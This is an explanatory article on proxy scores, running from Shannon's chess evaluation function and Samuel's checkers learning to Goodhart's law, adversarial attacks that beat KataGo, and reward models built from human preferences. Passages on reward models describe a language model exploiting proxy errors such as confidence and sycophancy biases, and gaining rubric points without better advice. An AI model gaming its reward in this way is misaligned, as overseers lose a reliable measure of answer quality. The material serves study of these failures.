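# Proxy Scores for Quantities That Cannot Be Measured: Evaluation Functions, Reward Models and Rubrics

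## What a proxy score is and why one is needed

A proxy score is a number that people compute in place of a quantity they care about but cannot measure, or cannot measure often enough. A chess program has to choose a move without being able to work out whether it wins, so it compares positions by a number calculated from the pieces on the board. A company that trains a language model (a program that generates text) to answer medical questions cannot track how every answer affects a patient, so it has someone mark the answers against a list of criteria and add up the points. Exam marks, credit scores and citation counts are also proxy scores.

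The quantity that matters is the *target*, and the number that stands in for it is the *proxy*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the target as a function G(s) and the proxy as a function M(s), each of which gives a number to every possible state s. This form fits all these cases, since a state may be a chess position, an answer or an exam candidate. The decision-maker would like to use G but does not know enough to do so, and uses M instead.

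Most proxies consist of *features*. A feature is one property that a person or program can measure, such as how many more queens White has than Black, or whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. A *weight* is the number that fixes how much a feature adds to the proxy. *Aggregation* is the rule that turns all the feature values into one score, and the commonest rule is addition:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₙfₙ

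Here each f is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. Shannon (1950) used this form in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, with weights of 9 for a queen and 1 for a pawn, and rubrics for grading medical answers usually have it too. A yes-or-no criterion enters as 1 or 0, and a fault has a negative weight. For example, an answer that meets two criteria worth 5 and 3 points and has a fault worth −4 scores 4. Features can also be combined in ways other than addition. In a driving test, one dangerous mistake fails the candidate however well the rest went. This rule is conjunctive, meaning that the features count only if all of them hold. A reward model, which is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, has no written list of features. It forms its own during training and still outputs a single number.

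### Why the target is out of reach

Every chess position has a well-defined value. Chess involves no chance after the choice of who moves first, and both players can see the whole position. From this Shannon, following the game theorists von Neumann and Morgenstern, concluded that every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. In principle, one could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards, but the number of lines makes this impractical. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

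A target of this kind has a fixed true value, and when the problem is small enough, we can find that value and check a proxy against it. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation shows which player can win from any position. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A rough scoring rule for Nim would therefore be easy to test. Some chess endings are also simple enough. In 1914 the engineer Torres y Quevedo built a device that forced checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. But a proxy that does well on small cases may not do well on large ones, where nobody can look up the answer.

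By contrast, there is no agreed procedure for measuring the quality of medical advice, and more computing power does not help. Two competent doctors can read the same answer and disagree on how to weigh caution against brevity, or how much a frightened patient needs to know. *Building less-flawed metrics*, which deals with measurement and incentive systems in general, lists four causes of failure. One is confusion about the goal itself, and the worse form of this is an incoherent goal. In such a case, a proxy such as a rubric is checked by measuring how far it agrees with another judgement, for instance that of a panel of physicians. If the panel and the rubric disagree about an answer, that alone does not show which is wrong, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose judgement counts.

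Other targets can be measured, but only late or with a lot of work or money. Medical records may show whether a patient recovered, but only months after the advice was given. A specialist can read one answer closely, but not a million. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives an example from science. Journals would ideally know whether other researchers will be able to replicate a study before accepting it, but that information does not exist yet. Money and time also limit how many reviewers read a paper and how many questions go into a standardised test. Under these constraints, people tend to use whatever data are easiest to get. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, a number computed from how often other papers cite a scientist's work, and *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes this choice largely to the figures already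 being available in a citation database. Nutrition researchers ask people what they ate for a similar reason, although the reports are inaccurate and easy to falsify.

When the target is slow or expensive to measure, evaluators can check the proxy by measuring the target on a sample of a few hundred cases. Comparing the two lets them estimate how large the proxy's errors are and whether its scores tend to be too high or too low. This is the most informative check that a proxy for an open-ended task is likely to get, but its results apply only to cases like those in the sample. If the system that produces the answers changes, evaluators need to draw a new sample.

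The obstacles often occur together. The outcome of medical advice comes late, and even then people may disagree about the advice, because how a patient fares doesn't reliably show whether the advice was sound.

### Estimates, definitions and components

With a typical proxy, we don't know how large the error is likely to be or whether it falls on either side equally often. A pollster who samples voters at random knows both from the sampling method. Shannon said that the chess principles behind his formula have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that there are probably counterexamples to every one. A proxy's errors can also run in one direction for a whole class of cases. For example, a rubric with points for recommending a visit to the doctor will overrate that advice for every trivial complaint.

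Even an unbiased estimate with known error can mislead when people use it to select the highest-scoring items. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus random noise, M = G + noise, and both target and noise follow bell curves around zero with the same spread. An item with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected target value of only 1, because noise usually accounts for part of a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. People can correct for it by arithmetic if they know the noise level, but for an ordinary proxy nobody does.

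A proxy is also different from a definition of the target. The rules of chess define checkmate, so a position that meets the definition is checkmate, whereas a position with a high evaluation can still be lost. A score is a proxy if one can coherently describe a case in which the score is high and the thing that matters is low. If an organisation defines quality as the rubric score, the score can no longer be wrong about quality, but it also no longer serves its purpose of estimating something else that matters.

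Even in chess, the target of a proxy score may not be obvious. Shannon pointed out that an exact evaluation would take only three values (win, draw, loss), while his formula gives a more or less continuous range, which he considered an advantage. A player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very hard one. This difference wouldn't matter if neither player ever made mistakes, so his formula may be a better proxy for the practical chances of fallible players than for the outcome under perfect play. The two targets can rank positions differently, so anyone testing the formula has to specify which one they mean.

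A feature may be a component of the target or only a sign of it. Correct dosage is a component of good medical advice, so correcting the dosage improves the advice even if nothing else changes. The length of an answer is at most a sign of thoroughness, because padding makes an answer longer without making it more thorough. Material in chess is also a sign, because a side wins by giving checkmate, however few pieces it has. Rubrics tend to mix components and signs in one list and add them up without distinguishing between them. Even a score made entirely of components can be a proxy, because the list is rarely complete.

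### Describing, choosing and training

How much these imperfections matter depends on how people use the score. They matter least when the score is only used for description. For example, a hospital that reports the average score of last year's answers needs a proxy that is accurate on average over those answers, and overrated answers may cancel out underrated ones.

A proxy score has to be more reliable when it is used to choose among given options. In the simplest scheme that Manheim and Garrabrant consider, the decision maker sets a threshold c and accepts only states whose proxy score M(s) is at least c. A chess machine that looks one move ahead is more selective, because it scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the highest score. Errors no longer cancel, because the options that the proxy overrates are the most likely to be chosen. However, scoring the options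 does not change them.

A system that generates text draws its options from a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its outputs. In a language model, the policy consists of the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question. The policy a system starts with is the *base policy*. *Best-of-n* means drawing n answers from a policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. This is a mild filter when n is 4, but when n is in the thousands it finds answers that a person sampling casually from the same policy would almost never see, and the proxy may never have been checked on such answers.

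Training a system to raise the score changes the outputs being scored. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted over many rounds to make high-reward outputs more probable. Researchers measure how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, taken over outputs drawn from the trained policy. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the base policy gave each of two answers half the time and the trained policy always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If doctors and the rubric agreed on a sample of base-policy answers, that agreement is good evidence about the rubric when the divergence is zero and weaker evidence as the divergence grows.

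Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting by a measure from intervening on the things that produce it, and illustrate intervention with a school. Two tests correlate because the same abilities help with both. A teacher then drills the pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores may well rise on both tests, but the drilling has altered one of the traits that made the scores correlate, so the correlation will probably fall. The score no longer carries the information it did when the teacher began to rely on it, even though the pupils have not necessarily become worse at anything.

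Central bankers ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. They wanted to control inflation, and many set targets for the money supply, an intermediate quantity that they might be able to manage. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that each country chose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the chosen measures seemed to have the most extreme breakdowns. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and called this "Goodhart's Law". He intended it as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 essay on audit in British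 universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the number that people must reach, which is the proxy, not the quantity behind it.

Goodhart later helped supply some of the missing analysis for the kind of score defined above. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a weighted sum that a statistician fits to unmanipulated past data and then publishes. The people it will score next, such as loan applicants, can push up any feature, at a cost that grows ever faster with the size of the push. They push each feature until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Since a unit of feature j gains wⱼ points, people manipulate the most heavily weighted features most if the costs are otherwise equal. With a cost of a²/2 for a push of size a, the best push equals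 the weight. Two features with weights 3 and 1 then receive pushes of 3 and 1, so the score rises by 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 points while the outcome it was meant to predict does not change.

In that example everyone gains the same 10 points, so the ranking stays the same and the statistician can correct the score by subtracting 10. But if the difficulty of inflating a feature depends on the percentage increase, as may be more realistic for financial statements, people add more to a feature when its true value is higher. In the same example, weights of 3 and 1 then act like weights of 12 and 2. The ranking can change in favour of people who already scored high on the more heavily weighted feature, and the statistician has to lower the weights instead.

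Both repairs require knowing how much money or effort manipulation takes. Hennessy and Goodhart also assume that changing a feature to raise the score never improves the outcome, which is too pessimistic for many uses. A language model trained against a medical rubric may learn to give better advice as well as to gain points without improving its advice, and a rise in the score could come from either.

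## Evaluation functions in game search

An evaluation function is a proxy for the value of a game position. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it applies the function to the positions where its search stops. Shannon estimated that a machine of his time would need 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move by searching to the end of the game. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that up to 100,000 of today's processor cores working together would be about 10⁸ times faster, which would still leave 10⁸² years.

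Looking up the answer is no more practical. Shannon considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but he put the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³. By 2012 a supercomputer had produced such tables for chess endings with seven pieces, which take up about 150 terabytes. Researchers solved the simpler game of checkers in 2007. But a chess game starts with 32 pieces, and for most of the game nobody knows the true value of the position.

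### Minimax

The standard way of looking ahead is *minimax*. White wants a high score and Black wants a low one, so the program assumes that White will pick the move with the highest value and Black will reply with the move that has the lowest. In a small example from Shannon, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program evaluates nine positions. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the move that leads to +1, even if another move could lead to a higher score, because Black would not choose the reply that allows it.

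The same rule works at any depth. Let V(P, d) be the value of position P when the program may still look d plies ahead, a *ply* being one move by one player:

- V(P, d) = the actual result, if the game is over at P
- V(P, d) = f(P), if d = 0
- V(P, d) = the largest V(P′, d − 1), if White is to move
- V(P, d) = the smallest V(P′, d − 1), if Black is to move

P′ is each position one move away, and f is the evaluation function. The program uses this proxy only when the search reaches its depth limit. If the game ends before then, the program uses the target instead.

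Searching deeper takes much more computation. Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side requires about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. In Shannon's small case, once the program knows that one move is worth +1 and finds a reply to another move that is worth −7, it can ignore the remaining replies to the second move, because White will not play it. Pruning avoids the most work when the program tries the best replies first. Marsland (1985), in *Evaluation-Function Factors*, pointed out that a program can also use its evaluation function to choose this order.

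### Shannon's formula

Shannon's example of an evaluation function adds up differences between the two sides. With Δ standing for White's number minus Black's, it is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + ...

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, so ΔQ is 1 if White has one queen more than Black. D counts doubled pawns, which share a file (column) with another pawn of their own colour. S counts backward pawns, which have fallen behind their neighbours and cannot safely advance. I counts isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file. M is mobility, measured as the number of legal moves.

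Suppose White has an extra knight and Black has two extra pawns. White also has one more doubled pawn than Black and six more legal moves. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so White is ahead by slightly more than a pawn. Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates. If each legal move counted for 0.05 instead of 0.1, the score would drop to 0.8.

The king's weight of 200 brings checkmate into the sum. It only has to be larger than everything else combined, so that no amount of material can make up for a lost king. The dots at the end stand for features that Shannon listed in an appendix, such as rooks on open files, passed pawns (which no enemy pawn can stop) and attacks on the squares next to a king. He wanted features whose effects last longer than the program can look ahead. He left out forks and discovered checks because a program handles these better by playing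 the moves through.

### Where the features and weights came from

Shannon took the piece values from the experience of chess players. He thought an experimental procedure should determine the weights, and he considered a higher-level program that would adjust them based on the results of games. But the methods he could think of did not seem very practical.

A decade later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described Samuel's program, which adjusted its own weights. It had 38 features besides the piece count and used 16 of them at a time in a weighted sum. Improving the weights required a measure of how good the score was, but the only measure available was the score itself. Samuel therefore had the program look ahead and use the score it found there to correct its score for the current position. A crude score does less harm when applied several plies later, because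 a positional advantage may already have turned into captured pieces.

At each turn the program therefore compared the score it had given directly to the position at its previous turn with the score that minimax now computed by searching further ahead. If the minimax score was higher, the direct score had probably been too low, and features that had contributed positively needed more weight. If it was lower, they needed less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and it set the weights from these correlations. It moved any feature that repeatedly had the weakest correlation to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

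Samuel tested this by having a learning copy of the program, Alpha, play a copy with fixed weights, Beta. In the first 28 games the learning was erratic. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Bad play by the opponent also often misled the program. Samuel made several changes, including smaller corrections when the later score was higher than expected, and ran another series. Over its first 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. The two series are not strictly comparable, because Beta took over Alpha's weights less often in the later one. Still, Samuel concluded that the program could learn to play better than the average player.

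Arthur Samuel didn't let his checkers program learn the weight for pieces. He noted that if the sign of this weight were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Comparing an early score with a later one makes the scores agree with each other, but the programmer has to specify that having more pieces than the opponent is good.

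In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which look up a value for a combination of features. He judged them much superior, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters. Chess programs used the weighted sum for much longer. Marsland treated the choice of weights as an ordinary optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve if someone finds a suitable cost function, which measures how badly a given set of weights performs.

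Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also added up features, but it used about 8,000 of them, built into special chips. Its designers set most of the weights by hand and tuned some automatically. Its strength came partly from this evaluation function and partly from speed, since it examined more than 100 million positions per second. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes faster hardware, which allowed deeper search trees, as a key reason for its success.

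Neural networks then replaced earlier evaluation functions. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) starts with random weights and plays against itself. From each position in these games, its network learns to predict the final result and the moves that search preferred. The search results serve as training targets, much as later scores did in Samuel's program, while the final result records what actually happened, at least between two copies of the same program.

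Stockfish, the strongest open-source chess program, used only a hand-written evaluation function until 2020. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, prints one such function for the middle game. It adds up terms for piece values, pawns, mobility, threats, space and king safety, mostly as one side's value minus the other's. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the hand-written function in version 16.1, released in February 2024. They train the network on very large sets of positions labelled with search scores and game results. A move changes few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, and the network is fast enough for a search that visits millions of positions per second.

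### From a score to a chance of winning

Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* explains the value of a position as the chances of winning, but a score of 1.1 pawns is not a probability. To turn one into the other, programmers collect positions from a large number of finished games, record the score and the result for each, and fit a curve. A common choice is the logistic curve:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(−s/k))

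Here s is the score in pawns, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The programmer chooses k so that the predictions come as close as possible to the recorded results. With k = 4, a score of 1.1 gives an expected result of 0.65, an extra knight gives 0.85 and an extra queen gives 0.99.

The right value of k depends on who played the games. An extra pawn matters less between beginners than between grandmasters, because a beginner may lose a queen two moves later. Stockfish's developers use games the program plays against itself to scale the displayed score so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, with most of the other games drawn. The score therefore estimates one of Shannon's two possible targets, the result between players of a particular strength, and gives little direct information about the other, the outcome of perfect play.

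Calibration does not change the moves a minimax program chooses, because the calibration curve always rises with the score and so preserves the ranking of positions. It matters when a program averages the values of many positions, or when developers want to mix search scores with game results in training. A calibrated score can be right on average but badly wrong about a recognisable kind of position. For example, positions with an expected result of 0.85 may include both easy wins and dead draws.

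### Where the score fails

Some errors disappear when the program looks a little further ahead. Hsu gives an ending in which White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, and Black has only a king on e8. The material is the same whoever has the move. If Black is to move, Black's king must step aside and the pawn becomes a queen. If White is to move, every legal move either loses the pawn or leaves Black without a legal move, which is a draw.

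Captures in progress are a more common problem. If White takes a queen and Black is about to take one back, Shannon's formula puts White nine points ahead for one ply. Shannon considered such a score meaningless and proposed that the program evaluate only "quiescent" positions, where nothing of this sort is pending. The program would keep searching, to a maximum of perhaps ten moves, if a piece attacked a higher-valued one, if a piece had more attackers than defenders, or if there was a check. Samuel's checkers program similarly searched three plies ahead by default, but continued if the last move had been a capture, if the next one would be, or if an exchange was possible.

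Modern programs call this extension *quiescence search*. To save time, they often estimate the outcome of a series of captures on one square without playing it through. If a white pawn takes a defended knight and a black piece takes the pawn, White gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. Hsu warns that the estimate is imprecise because a capture can open or close another piece's line of attack on the square.

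In the 1970s, Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, described a fault that is harder to fix, which he named the *horizon effect*. Suppose that a program playing White searches exactly six plies ahead, and that White cannot save a trapped bishop, which Black can take on the sixth ply. The program counts the loss of the bishop as three points. But if White first offers a pawn that Black has to take at once, the bishop's capture moves to the eighth ply, beyond the horizon. The program then counts only the lost pawn, so it prefers this line. After those two plies, the bishop is again six plies from capture, and the program may offer another pawn. White eventually loses both the bishop and the pawns.

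Hsu presents quiescence search as the answer to the horizon effect. It works if the delayed loss is a capture that is already possible when the normal search stops, but not if the opponent first needs a quiet move, such as bringing up another attacker. Searching deeper moves the horizon further away, but a program can still postpone some losses past it.

Searching deeper may not help at all in a *fortress*, a position where the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side cannot make progress, even with a large advantage in material. One example is a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king that has reached the corner where the pawn would promote. If the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, it can never drive the king out, and the game is a draw. Shannon's formula still gives the stronger side 3 for the bishop and 1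 for the pawn, minus 0.5 because the pawn is isolated, for a total of 3.5 before mobility.

Searching ten plies deeper in this ending leads to more positions with the same bishop and pawn, and so to about the same score. A game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but the search would have to look 100 plies ahead to reach that draw. This ending has only four pieces, so the program can look it up in an endgame table. Larger fortresses have too many pieces for the tables. Stockfish gradually reduces its score as the fifty-move count rises, but this does not identify the fortress any earlier.

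### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Chess programmers found that looking further ahead made their programs stronger. In the early 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl examined model games in which looking further ahead made play worse, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*. In one of these, the P-game, players take turns dividing a board of randomly marked squares into parts and keeping one part, until a single square is left. The mark on that square decides who wins.

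A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the evaluation function can return only "won" or "lost" for the player to move and is wrong 10% of the time at every depth. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. For the share L of lost positions to be the same at every depth, L must equal (1 − L)², so L is about 38%.

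Suppose the program judges a position by looking one ply ahead instead. A lost position looks won if the program misjudges at least one of the two successors, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A won position looks lost only if both successors seem won for the opponent, which happens about 7% of the time. The average error rate is 0.38 × 19% + 0.62 × 7%, or nearly 12%, which is worse than the 10% of direct evaluation. Repeating the calculation gives 14% at two plies and 19% at four. The error rate grows because minimax picks out extreme values, so a single error can decide the result, and a deeper tree has more places for one to occur.

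The calculation depends on several premises, and chess violates most of them:

- Neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In chess, a side that is winning will usually still be winning after any sensible pair of moves.
- The evaluation function makes independent errors. In chess the errors come in clusters, since a program that misjudges a fortress will misjudge it after the next move too. Minimax then passes on an error without making it larger, though it does not correct it either.
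- The error rate is the same at every depth. Chess scores generally become more reliable as material comes off the board and advantages become concrete, which is also what Samuel relied on in checkers.
- Every line of play has the same length. In chess, checkmates and forced draws occur at many depths, and the search gets their exact values. Pearl drew attention to the importance of such early endings.
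- The evaluation function returns very few different values. Shannon's has steps of a tenth of a pawn.
- There are many moves to choose from. This one does hold in chess, with its 30 or so legal moves per position, and it makes pathology more likely.

Nau and colleagues brought the various explanations together in 2010. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reports that they found pathology to be strongest when the game has many moves per position, nearby positions have weakly related values, and the evaluation function has few distinct values. Pathology was not widespread in real games, but it could occur in certain sub-games of chess and in variations of Kalah, a game in which players move seeds between pits. The success of deep search in chess therefore depends on properties of chess and its evaluation functions, not on the minimax rule alone.

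### Attacks on strong Go programs

In ordinary play, errors in the evaluation function do damage when they happen to come up, but an opponent who knows where they are can steer the game towards them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations step by step, concentrating on promising moves. A neural network trained by self-play gives values to the positions reached, and the search averages them. The number of *visits* measures how much search goes into one move.

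The attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Its strategy is to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. In later tests, it could still beat KataGo when KataGo used up to 10 million visits. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it.

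Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of the self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This share was 0.08% at first and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The second was to train defender and attacker in turn for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After each defence, the researchers trained new attackers against the finished program.

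| Defence | Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training from attack positions | KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training from attack positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | 65,536 | 42% |
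| Transformer network | New program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some kind of ring. The defended programs learned to beat the attacks they had trained on. The nine-round defender, for example, lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. But a ring of a different size, or with different stones inside it, defeated it again, although a human player would find the variations about equally easy to handle. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the latest attacks to the training data, but the May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games to another new attacker.

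More search often helped the defenders. One attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but was much less effective with more search. The defences also made attacks harder to develop, since the new attackers took more computing power to train than the original one. But the attacker that won 42% of games against the nine-round defender still needed only 26% as much computing power to train as that defender.

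The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network alone is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents with its own habits may never have its mistakes exploited. They have not tested this directly, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better. They suggest training against a wider variety of attackers or maintaining a population of different strategies.

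### What more computation reaches

The Go results limit what one can expect from search, but game programs still have an advantage over most users of proxy scores, because each additional ply brings the search closer to positions where the rules decide the result. When a line ends in checkmate, the program doesn't need the evaluation function there, and minimax passes the exact result back up the tree. If a chess program overvalues a sacrifice and the refutation is nine plies away, a nine-ply search can correct the mistake without any change to its evaluation weights. AlphaZero and KataGo also use exact results in training, since every self-play game ends in a win, loss or draw.

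A language model trained against a reward model has no equivalent of checkmate. The same reward model scores every new batch of answers, so sampling more answers produces more proxy scores but no measurement of how good any answer is. If the reward model overvalues confident answers, further training gives the language model more opportunity to exploit that error and no evidence that it is an error. Correcting it requires information from outside the training loop, such as new human judgements. How quickly optimising against the reward model lowers the actual quality of answers is an empirical question.

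An evaluation function also has to be checked against true results in the kinds of positions it misjudges. KataGo's training included the true results of millions of games, but few of them contained the rings of stones that would have exposed its error. During an attack, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the ring's capture, and until then it relies on the same network that rates the ring as safe.

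## Reward models learned from comparisons

Developers train a reward model to score answers when nobody can write a scoring formula like Shannon's. Few people could say how many points to add for a clear explanation or subtract for a missing warning, but most can read two answers and pick the one they prefer.

### From choices to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take a prompt x and have a language model write two answers to it.
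2. Ask someone which answer is better, and record one as chosen and the other as rejected.
3. Repeat this for thousands of prompts, and fit a score r(x, y) that tends to be higher for chosen answers than for rejected ones.
4. Use the fitted score as the reward when training the language model.

Step 3 needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives every item a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then:

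P(answer 1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of being preferred, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Apart from the units, this is the curve that chess programmers use to turn a lead in pawns into an expected result. It also assumes that if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time, which may not be true of real annotators.

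Training lowers the average of the following loss over all recorded pairs:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

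In step 4, the training algorithm looks for a policy with a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The ideal solution has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take from earlier work:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × e^(r/β)

With β = 1, if one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by 2.7. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the ratio by 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the size of the gaps between scores affects the trained policy even when the ranking stays the same.

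### A weighted sum of unnamed features

Most reward models are language models with a new last layer. The network converts the prompt and answer into a list of typically a few thousand numbers, h₁ to hₙ, and the last layer computes their weighted sum, as in Shannon's evaluation function. Shannon chose his features and knew what each one meant, but a reward model's features and weights both come from training, and the features are unlabeled. A single h may respond to a mixture of tone, topic and layout, so a developer cannot adjust its weight the way a chess programmer can adjust the weight for mobility. The score is also additive only in these hidden features, so the same warning might add a lot to the score of an answer about medicines and nothing to the score of one about cooking.

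Researchers can identify some of the features afterwards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, averaged the hidden numbers separately for wordy and concise answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that indicates wordiness, which they can remove from h before the last layer computes the score. This worked for length and expressions of doubt, but much less well for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, which does not seem to lie along a single direction. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead uses a second network to re-express h as features that are easier to interpret, and a developer can then change the weights of those features.

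Another approach is to name the features first. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness. A small second network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that add up to one. For any one prompt, the final score is close to an ordinary weighted sum. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, does not reduce ArmoRM to one fixed direction.

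ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, against 85.7 for the Bradley-Terry model whose network it reuses. Most of the gain came from the harder chat comparisons, and it did slightly worse on ordinary chat. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a small advantage for Bradley-Terry, but its best Bradley-Terry model started from a network that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. Neither result shows that named attributes make a reward model much more or less accurate. Named attributes do make a score easier to inspect, but the helpfulness score is still a weighted sum of unnamed features. A rubric goes further by spelling out each criterion.

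### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a score of 3 is good, since two terrible answers can have the same gap as two excellent ones.

Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores does not affect best-of-n, which compares answers to the same prompt. It does not change the ideal trained policy either, because the resulting factor is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of answers to many different prompts, and there the constants affect which answers are kept.

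In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to score four answers to each of 378 prompts. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The answers that the models placed in the top 30% had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtracted averages had therefore contained useful information, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not require this.

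In a second experiment, they trained small models to match the average human rating for each prompt as well as the differences between answers. At the larger of two sizes, this improved the selected answers by 0.12 points over a model that learned only the differences. The differences-only model ranked answers within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%.

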